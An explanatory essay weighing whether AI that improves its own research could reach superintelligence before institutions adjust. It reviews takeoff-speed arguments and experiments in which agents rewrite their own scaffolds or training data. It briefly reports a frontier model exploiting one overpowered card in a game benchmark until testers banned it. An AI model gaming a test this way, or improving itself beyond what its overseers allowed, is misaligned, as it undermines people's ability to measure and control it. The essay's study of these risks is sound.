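# Could self-improving AI go from AGI to superintelligence faster than institutions can adjust?

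## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that outperforms large organisations of humans on most of those tasks. Many of the largest AI developers now aim to build AGI within the next decade. Some researchers think ASI could follow within months, because by then AI would be doing the research that produces better AI. Governments usually take years to adapt laws, regulation and treaties to a new technology. The claim is therefore that ASI could arrive before institutions have adjusted to AGI.

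### How far apart AGI and ASI are

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a fairly low bar. The median human does not do machine-learning research, so a system that only just met this definition might contribute little to improving AI. In practice, though, the first AGI would be very uneven. Current models already exceed people in many respects and fall short in others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. AI research could well be one of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would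 bring a large commercial advantage.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI, which must be superhuman in virtually every domain of human interest. This rules out systems such as AlphaGo that excel at one thing. They compare ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison uses 2010 technology because with later technology the experts might first build an ASI and let it solve the problem. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so no individual copy has to be exceptionally capable.

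Nobody has a test that would show when AI reaches AGI or superintelligence. General ability is a continuum, and Genewein and colleagues warn that people might not easily recognise an ASI even if they had one. Any estimate of how long the transition takes therefore depends on where its author sets the start and end points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, set the end point even higher, at an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined.

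### Recursive self-improvement and Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument for a rapid ascent in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is one such kind of work, this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good only implies that the process repeats, with the first machine building a second, which builds a third. Chalmers states this explicitly in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis from 2010, in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent ones.

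The argument is persuasive that AI would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Each generation may be only slightly better than the last and take more resources to build, and the argument doesn't establish how long a generation lasts. Much of the later literature is an attempt to fill those two gaps.

Writers often use three terms from that literature interchangeably. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them: the singularity is a hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that would lead there, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism driving that process. Chan and colleagues define the explosion as a dramatic acceleration, caused by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less.

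Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the research that produces better AI, which then improves that research further. Ord uses the term broadly, whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, whether systems edit their own files or build entirely new systems, and whether the gains lead to an explosion or fizzle out. In this sense, the process has already begun in weak forms, such as engineers using AI to help design the chips that AI runs on. Observing recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is therefore poor evidence that an explosion will follow.

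A stricter usage asks whether the ability to improve is itself improving. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X* is whatever the process modifies, *Φ* is the feedback on how well it works, and *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and applies the ones it selects. The subscript *k* counts rounds. A fixed improver can go on producing better systems for many rounds without getting any better at producing them. The process becomes recursive when *X* includes the improver. Liu and colleagues stress that gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next, and that a rising score on tasks does not by itself show that the improver has become stronger.

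### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom distinguished three kinds by how much time people would have to respond. AI Impacts, a site that collects research on such questions, lists their durations as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. In a slow takeoff, governments could try one policy after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, people could apply existing systems to the new problem but could not build new ones, such as a surveillance regime or a set of security protocols. In a fast one, people might notice nothing until it was over, and the outcome would depend on preparations already in place.

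A transition of months is a moderate takeoff on this scale. At that speed, the case that AI would outpace institutions is much stronger for those that do not yet exist than for those that already have powers and staff.

Authors use "slow" and "fast" takeoff to mean different things, so it is safer to state how long a takeoff would last. AI Impacts reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years is extraordinarily fast by historical standards, and a legislature living through it would be unlikely to consider it slow. Christiano's measure also tracks the whole economy, but an acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before it had much economic effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)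 treats that possibility as crucial to the case for a rapid takeoff.

### Five loops and three kinds of improvement

The case for a short takeoff rests on several feedback loops which could run at once. Five come up repeatedly.

- Memory: a system keeps what it learned on one task and starts the next one better prepared.
- Experimentation: a system proposes changes to AI methods, tests them, and uses the results to choose better tests.
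- Parallel research: a developer runs many copies of a capable system, so that every gain in ability or efficiency enlarges the research workforce.
- Access to resources: better AI earns or saves money, data and computing power, which then go into making AI better still.
- Self-update: a system changes its own training procedure, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its scaffold (the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working), and the changed system makes the next change.

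Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement differently, into three kinds modelled on human evolution. The "genetic" kind works through the design of code, model architectures, training algorithms and chip layouts. The "memetic" kind works through accumulated knowledge, meaning any product of past effort that saves effort later, such as a software tool, a proof or a file of notes. The "cooperative" kind works through division of labour. Specialists use resources more efficiently, and the savings support a larger group, which has room for more specialists. In their example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm and hunt, whatever textbooks he had.

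Memory is clearly memetic. Self-update is genetic when the system rewrites its code or training procedure, but closer to memetic when it only retrains its weights on its own output, because its design doesn't change. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go by retraining on games against itself under a fixed design. Experimentation first produces knowledge, which becomes part of the design when someone builds it into the next system.

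Parallel research belongs with division of labour, although Genewein and colleagues observe that today's AI groups often gain efficiency by doing many things at once, and that specialisation among the copies is often superficial. A bigger group on a fixed budget provides a one-off gain. The gain becomes recursive only if the group's work frees resources that make the next group larger or better.

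Access to resources fits the scheme least well. Saving computing power through specialisation counts as cooperative, and designing a better chip counts as genetic. But using customer revenue to build new data centres is closer to ordinary scaling, which Genewein and colleagues treat as a separate route to ASI.

### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the claim can take the form of an argument.

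1. The loops can run with little human work.
2. Each round gains more than the rising difficulty of research takes away.
3. Rounds are short.
4. Institutions do not speed up to match.

Therefore ASI would follow AGI sooner than institutions could put a working response in force.

The self-improvement loops do not have to be fully automatic, but the tasks left to people limit the speedup. If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly, and people did the remaining tenth, in sequence, at their old speed, the project would go ten times faster and no more, however good the AI became. Even a tenfold speedup could condense a decade of AI development into a year, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) illustrates. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. What happens at that point is partly a choice, since a company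 could keep people in the loop to check the work and accept the delay.

Of these premises, economists have examined the one about difficulty most closely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) say an explosion can occur only if AI improves itself faster than new ideas become harder to find. Bostrom expressed the same relationship as the ratio of the skilled effort going into a system to the system's resistance to improvement. Both may rise, in which case the result depends on which rises faster. The premise does not have to hold indefinitely, since gains that faded after two years would still be enough if AI had gone from AGI to ASI by then.

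Ord shows that growth cannot head towards a vertical line on the graph unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A developer can use better software in research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues note, but better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. Even for software, training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every round needed a new training run of that length, a year would allow at most four rounds, so getting from AGI to superintelligence within a year would have to take no more than four generations of models. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though it is unclear how far that can go.

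The premise about institutions is more about people than machines. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask the reader to imagine the science, technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have about twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The compression matters because human thought, conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. In another version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its usual pace, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

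People have more power to make this premise false than any of the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to adopt AI tools for decision-making before the period begins, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research and adaptation to risks. They add that the effect would be uneven. In cyber security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. AI might also help design a vaccine against a new virus quickly, but manufacturing it, shipping it and vaccinating people one by one would still take time.

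### Two durations

The conclusion is that AI could go from AGI to ASI in less time than institutions need to adjust, measured from when they notice a change to when they have a working response in force. The premises about human work, difficulty and round length concern the length of the transition, and the remaining premise concerns adjustment time. The claim fails if the transition is slow enough or institutions adjust quickly enough. For example, a one-year transition would be too fast for a legislature that needs three years to pass and apply a new law, but not for a regulator that already has the necessary powers and can use them in two months. If the transition took ten years, the legislature would also have enough time.

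*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes three positions on takeoff speed, and only the rapid one, in which years of progress happen in months or weeks, makes the interval between AGI and superintelligence as short as the claim requires. On the gradual view, AI accelerates AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and getting from human-level to substantially superhuman AI takes years. On the "persistent bottleneck" view, fundamental constraints limit the pace whatever part AI plays in research. The gradual view also gives institutions more warning, because the early, modest acceleration could prompt them to start responding well before AGI. They would have less warning if the acceleration stayed hidden inside a few companies.

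If one of the premises about the loops is false, the case for a short interval is weaker, but the interval could still be short. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large organised groups of AGIs. They estimate that effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) is already growing roughly tenfold a year, which would be a thousandfold in three years if it continued. This growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but whether it would be enough to reach ASI is an open question.

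The argument also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Bostrom allowed that a person might expect a very long wait for human-level machines and then very rapid progress to superintelligence. Someone else could expect AGI next year and ASI decades later. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't affect the question of what such a machine could do once built. The date of AGI does affect the comparison indirectly, because a later arrival gives institutions more years to prepare, and whatever they finish beforehand shortens the time they need to adjust.

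## Can AI systems with memory build up ability from their own work?

Memory is the easiest of the five loops to start, because a developer can add it to an existing model without retraining. Persistent memory is information that a system keeps from one task to the next, in files, a database or its weights. Continual learning is stronger, because it requires the system to gain lasting skill from experience after deployment without losing the skills it had before. A system can have a lot of persistent memory and very little continual learning, just as an employee can keep thorough notes and still keep making the same mistakes.

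### How a model with fixed weights keeps what it learns

The weights of a language model normally stay the same once its developer has released it. During a task the model works from its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. On a long task the text outgrows the window, and the scaffold "compacts" it by replacing the older parts with a summary. When the task ends, the window is cleared. Anything the system is to use next week therefore has to go into a store outside the model, usually in a cycle like this:

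1. The agent (a model that acts through tools) attempts a task, and the scaffold records what it did.
2. The agent or a second model judges whether the attempt worked, ideally with an outside check such as a software test.
3. The agent writes down whatever seems worth keeping, which may be a note, a piece of code, a new tool or a worked solution.
4. When a new task arrives, the scaffold searches the store for entries that resemble it and puts them into the context window.
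5. The agent uses the entries, and the result may lead it to correct or delete some of them.

Developers often package the entries as "skills", files of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task requires them. The model itself doesn't change, so without the store it performs exactly as it did at release. It can use only as much of the store as fits in its context window. It also has to put everything it learns into words or code, and much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to write down.

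A developer can make the gains permanent by training the next model on records of successful work. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that something similar already happens, with models that reason at length producing better training data for their successors. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built on assignments from 89 professional roles, defines continual learning to include changes to both a model's parameters and its stored state. An agent can save a note to its stored state in seconds, but its developer decides when to run the training that changes parameters.

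### AlphaZero's cycle of search and distillation

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, is the clearest example of a system that turns its own work into lasting ability. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*. These are quick estimates, made without looking ahead. The program then explores several hundred continuations, mostly of moves that look promising. The share of the search spent on each move gives a second, better set of probabilities, *π*. The program plays on until the game ends with a result, *z*, of a win, a draw or a loss.

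Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p*

together with a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part pulls the forecast towards the real result. The second part pulls the network's quick judgement towards what the search concluded. This is distillation: the network learns to see at a glance what previously took a long calculation. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds still better moves, and these become the next training targets.

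Search greatly improves play at any given stage. DeepMind rated the trained network of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go, at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it, a gap at which the weaker version would almost never win. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on DeepMind's hardware. Its rating climbed steeply at first and then flattened.

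Few kinds of work suit this cycle as well as chess. The rules determine the result of every game with certainty, checking it takes very little computation, and the program can play as many games as its hardware allows. Software with good tests and mathematics with computer-checked proofs come close. Business strategy is much less suitable because its results take months to appear and depend on much besides the strategy.

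### The argument from pooled learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* made the best-known case that learning on the job could lead to superintelligence, although it argued for longer timelines. Patel thought that the models of the time were much less useful than their test scores implied because they could not learn from feedback as a human employee does. But he expected very fast change once a developer solved this problem. Companies would put copies of the model to work throughout the economy, each copy would learn its job, and the developer would combine what they had learned. One model would then be learning every job in the world at once. Patel argued that such a model might soon amount to a superintelligence even without further progress in algorithms.

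A human surgeon can't copy thirty years of experience into a trainee, and nobody lives long enough to master a thousand professions. The argument doesn't depend on automating AI researchers, so it could hold even if the other loops turned out to be weak.

This approach would still need some new algorithms, because developers have not yet built a system that learns on the job as well as a person does. Pooling this learning also produces breadth more readily than depth. A model that had learned every existing job would know what the best practitioners know, but to outperform large organisations of experts, it would have to combine that knowledge to do things none of them could do.

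### How much memory stores add

Two experiments from 2025 measured how much a memory store helps a model with fixed weights. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) had agents carry out tasks on simulated websites, such as an online shop and a discussion forum. After each task, a model judged the attempt and wrote short strategies based on it, including lessons from failures. The agent then retrieved the most relevant strategies for later tasks. With this memory, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 48.8% of tasks, compared with 40.5% without it. Two other models, which were stronger or differently trained, gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Retrieving one past experience worked better than retrieving several at once.

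Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, gave an agent a "playbook" of separate entries that it extended and corrected as it worked. They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without the playbook and 59.4% with it. This large gain depended on good feedback. On financial tasks where the agent had no reliable sign of whether its answers were right, it could perform worse with a playbook than without one.

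Better models have since overtaken these gains. *Learning by Doing* (2026), from Zep, a company that sells memory software for agents, calls AppWorld saturated. The paper draws its skills from the solutions of a frontier model that passes 97.3% of the tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and set-ups differ, but replacing the model evidently did more than adding a memory to the old one. Memory could still help with harder work, where the same model passes 57.2% of a set of customer-support tasks for a bank and 52.8% of a set of office operations under written company policies.

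### Merging, transfer and error

Pooled learning works only if developers can merge the experience of many copies of an AI system, lessons from one task help with others, and mistakes do not build up faster than knowledge.

Merging what the copies learn is routine when they produce training data for a single model. Thousands of processors generated AlphaZero's games in parallel, and one network learned from all the games. Merging is much harder when each copy has been changing its own weights, because averaging networks that have learned different things can damage the skills of both. Training one network on a stream of new jobs can also erase old skills, unless the developer keeps mixing in examples of the old work.

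A shared store of text avoids both problems, since a developer can merge two stores by copying files. The difficulty then is finding the right file. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a controlled experiment in which agents choosing from a simple list did worse as the list grew to between 64 and 128 skills. Researchers have built better search methods and tested one on a pool of about 80,000 skills. If a million copies each contributed one skill, the library would be more than twelve times as large as that pool.

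Adding new abilities to an AI system can weaken its existing ones. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents as their scaffold gains tools, skills and specialist helper agents while the model's weights stay the same. Some frontier agents got worse at tasks they had previously solved. The worst score for retaining earlier abilities was −34.7%, when helper agents were added.

Evidence on transfer is mixed, and the tests tend to be set up in ways that favour it. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five domains, each with 100 tasks ordered by difficulty and by how much the skills from one could help with the next. Agents that worked through the tasks in sequence generally did better than agents that started each task fresh, but the gains varied substantially between models and domains. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) keeps the lessons from each family of related tasks separate, so it measures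 whether experience with one kind of workflow helps with harder examples of the same kind. Patel's argument requires much more, because lessons from accounting would have to coexist with lessons from chemistry, and preferably improve them.

The lessons that agents write are also not very good yet. *SkillLearnBench* compared four ways for agents to generate their own skills, using 20 tasks that depend on having the right skill. The generated skills fell well short of human-written ones. In *AhaBench* (2026), agents did better with hints but lost much of the gain when the hints were removed, which suggests that they had followed the advice without learning the idea behind it.

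Errors can accumulate in an agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote all its notes at every step. With 18,282 tokens (word fragments) of notes, the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, it cut the notes to 122 tokens and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Their playbook prevents this by changing a few entries at a time. Gradual decline is harder to prevent. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents less reliable when the environment carried over from task to task than when it was reset. Training the agents on sequences of tasks improved their reliability, so this weakness may come partly from training on isolated tasks.

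When copies of an agent share a store of notes, a false lesson can reach all of them instead of affecting only one. One remedy is to test a skill before sharing it and count both the failures it fixes and the new ones it causes. That works well for code, but a trustworthy test of advice on negotiating a contract would be slow and expensive.

### Learning on the job in 2026

The most informative test of practice so far is *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex card-based game obscure enough that models were unlikely to have memorised it. Epoch AI gave them the rulebook, encouraged them to take notes, and told them that only the last fifth of their 10 or 30 playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below that of an expert human,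 who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

The agents practised badly. The choice of cards before each game matters a great deal, so a sensible learner would try many combinations, but each model used a single type of deck in at least half of its exploratory games. The agents also kept taking avoidable damage, which exhausted their cards. When the researchers gave them a guide with an experienced player's advice, they gained between 2 and 3.5 objectives. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, since the agents also struggled to act on good ones. A more detailed guide later produced a larger improvement.

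Frontier models' scores for learning from repeated play rose between July and October. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's running record, defines a learning score as the best result at the end of a long run minus the best result of an agent that gets only two playthroughs. In July these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting from having ten playthroughs instead of two, and other frontier models gained two or three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now plays better on average than the median of a small group of human participants, and frontier models occasionally match the best of these participants. Some of Astra's initial jump came from exploiting a single powerful card. The best human player had found the same trick, and Epoch AI has since banned the card from the test.

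*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with AI agents on games whose rules they had to discover. After an episode that went worse than before, students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents also repeated themselves more from one episode to the next. The best humans did better in games that required finding a new strategy, while agents did better in games that rewarded long, exact sequences of actions. Research depends heavily on finding new strategies, so agents' apparent weakness at this matters to whether AI could improve itself quickly.

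Tests modelled on office work have produced similar results. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), which gives agents a stream of tasks like those a new employee would receive, found significant deficiencies in exploration and continual learning. The start-up Skyfall AI has built a platform called Morpheus to study this problem in a simulated warehouse that never resets, so the consequences of each decision persist. Its July 2026 launch announcement includes no scores. An investor's remark there that language models would not learn continually is weak evidence, because the company sells an alternative to them. An earlier test by the same company, *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), had agents run a simulated amusement park and found persistent weaknesses in long-range planning and in learning from limited experience. The models in that study are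 now a year old, which is a long time given how quickly the board-game results changed.

Frontier models in late 2026 are therefore capable of continual learning, but only in a shallow form. Agents can improve over a few dozen hours of practice by writing better notes, and each generation of models does this better. *AhaBench*, which tested only agents with fixed weights, still concludes that frontier agents are "not yet continual learners".

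### Whether the gains compound

Gains compound if what a system learns in one round helps it learn more in the next, but level off if practice gradually uses up what there is to learn. A score that rises over ten attempts could fit either pattern, so the later rounds are needed to tell them apart.

The evidence suggests that a single model with fixed weights levels off as it practises. Epoch AI ran some agents for 18 playthroughs instead of 10 and dropped the longer runs in September because they had added little. Most of those runs predate the models that learn best, so Opus 5.5 might gain more from extra practice. But there is also reason to expect a limit from how these systems are built. Liu and colleagues distinguish the thing that improves from the improver. Here the notes improve, but the ability to write, find and apply them is part of the improver and resides mainly in weights that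 do not change. An agent could write itself advice on taking better notes, but it would have to follow that advice with the same model.

The trend is steeper across generations of models. Learning scores rose from about zero to between two and five objectives in three months, which means that the models got better at learning. This improvement came from developers training new models, not from the agents' notes. Gains from memory would compound if the agents' accumulated experience were an important part of that training, as AlphaZero's games were in its own, and if each new model then gathered more useful experience than the last. Each round would take as long as the developer needed to collect the records, discard the bad ones and train on the rest, no matter how many millions of copies were taking notes.

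## Can AI systems keep improving their own code and weights?

An agent that could rewrite its scaffold or retrain its weights, instead of only keeping notes, could get better at making improvements, so later rounds might gain more than earlier ones. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025, and all raised their scores on some test. Few experiments checked whether the system had also become better at making improvements.

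### From proof to testing

The strictest design for a self-modifying system is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its goal. The goal is typically the total reward it can expect during the rest of its lifetime,

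*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

where *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the present and *T* is the last step.

The proof searcher works through possible rewrites and proofs about them until it proves that making a certain rewrite now leads to a higher *u* than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is would let the machine keep searching, so the proof also shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one.

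The proofs are hard to find. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power might have to pass over changes that would have helped. A real machine would also have to pass over any change that it couldn't prove useful with the time and memory available, which for systems built on language models means practically every change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a coding agent, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different set-up. Because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a language model will react, they replaced proof with experiment, making each change and measuring whether the new version does better.

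Experiments can test any change, including one that nobody understands, but they give a much weaker guarantee than a proof would. A test covers only a sample of tasks, its result depends partly on luck, and a system can do well on it for the wrong reasons.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, including its tools and workflow. The model inside it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays fixed. Every version that still runs and can still edit code goes into an archive. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. Keeping weaker versions is useful because they sometimes lead to better ones. Two versions in the best agent's lineage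 scored below their parents.

A run had 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and change requests from software projects. The share of tasks the system solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The system had added features that a human engineer might well have chosen, such as replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

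The gains carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the starting score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench, up from 20%.

There is some evidence that the agent got better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, and that version's gains tapered off quickly while the full system kept improving. This makes sense because an agent that writes better code is better at rewriting its own code, but the link is specific to programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily be better at modifying itself.

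A successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that proposes changes, and it can edit both parts. After 100 rounds, its accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an AI reviewer designed by people. The first version scored 0% because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so the increase overstates how much its predictions improved.

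They then separately tested the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. They took the version produced by earlier runs and had it develop agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it raised accuracy from 0% to 62%, whereas the original improver typically made no progress. It had built itself a tracker of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked and why. This is the clearest demonstration so far of a system improving its ability to improve, although the starting agent again failed on formatting, so part of the acquired skill may be fixing such basic faults. The advantage also faded when the whole system could modify itself for 200 rounds. It reached 64% with the transferred program and 61% from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred program provided a head start, but the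 results do not show that it led to higher final accuracy.

Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the system chooses a parent agent. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system rates each agent by how well all its descendants perform. This is closer to measuring the ability to improve, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce excellent descendants.

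### Models that write their own training data

A better scaffold can only make better use of the model inside it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model change its own weights. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads something new, such as a passage of text, and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. A standard training procedure then updates the weights from *θ* to *θ*′:

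*θ*′ = SFT(*θ*, SE)

where SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given examples. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and training data the model wrote itself worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The skill also carried over to larger bodies of text than the model could have read at once. In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its self-edits led to the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the reinforcement learning. That test used only 11 puzzles for training and 8 for evaluation, and the researchers had picked them all because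 the model could solve them with the right training.

SEAL improves its ability to improve in a narrow sense, because it trains the skill of updating itself. People still supply the texts and the test questions, and the training procedure stays fixed. The follow-up *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that improves the scaffold, but its experiments, like SEAL's, limit self-edits to training data and settings.

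In more recent work, AI agents design the training of another model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, without harming general ability. The best methods worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When results hold at a larger scale, a developer can test an idea cheaply on a small model before paying for a big training run. However, the process would become a loop only if the newly trained model took over as the researcher.

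### Automated experiments on algorithms

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, searches for better algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the search builds on the best ones. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to production chip circuits. Google also used it to speed up code for training Gemini, the family of models on which AlphaEvolve runs. This feedback loop is slow because AlphaEvolve benefits only when Google trains a new Gemini and installs it. Each problem also needs its own evaluator, and a faster matrix multiplication helps the next search only if someone puts it to use.

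The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote autoresearch, a program that one person can run on a single graphics processor. It gives an agent the code that trains a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal essay on the field, reports that about 20 of roughly 700 changes were kept. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by 11%, and they also worked on a network with twice as many layers. The changes improved the training code but not the agent that proposed them.

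Recursive, a company founded to automate AI research, has taken such loops further. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a news digest, relays a company researcher's report that a single system, without being adjusted for each task, set records on two challenges in training small language models and on benchmarks of low-level code for graphics processors. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, says in a press release from Amazon (2026), whose cloud service Recursive uses, that the system can outperform years of human optimisation, and he predicts that this advantage will compound. The records support his first claim, but the advantage would compound only if the system's discoveries improved its own research, which a benchmark record cannot establish.

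### AIDE² and the ignition test

The most thorough experiment is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model or designing an algorithm. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own scaffold. The grade of a research agent *a* is

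*g*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σ *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tasks, *x*ᵢ is the solution the agent submits for task *i*, and *r*ᵢ is that solution's score on data the agent never sees. Every agent gets the same budget in dollars, so a higher grade has to come from a better method and cannot come from more computing.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. It is unclear which changes produced the gain. The original agent put its entire history into every prompt, while the final one used short summaries. This made its prompts about fifty times smaller on two benchmarks and left money for more attempts. The final agent also alternated between several strategies instead of always refining its best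 solution.

The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these, on weather forecasting, was unlike any task in the run. An earlier version, from round 47, did slightly better on it than the final agent, so a higher grade did not always mean better performance on other tasks.

Each rewrite averaged about two hours, including the tests, whereas training a frontier model takes months. Scaffold improvements could therefore go through thousands of rounds in a one-year transition. But the experiment was not fully recursive, because the engineers' agent wrote all 99 proposals. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, the improver stayed fixed. The successful rewrites came at rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up.

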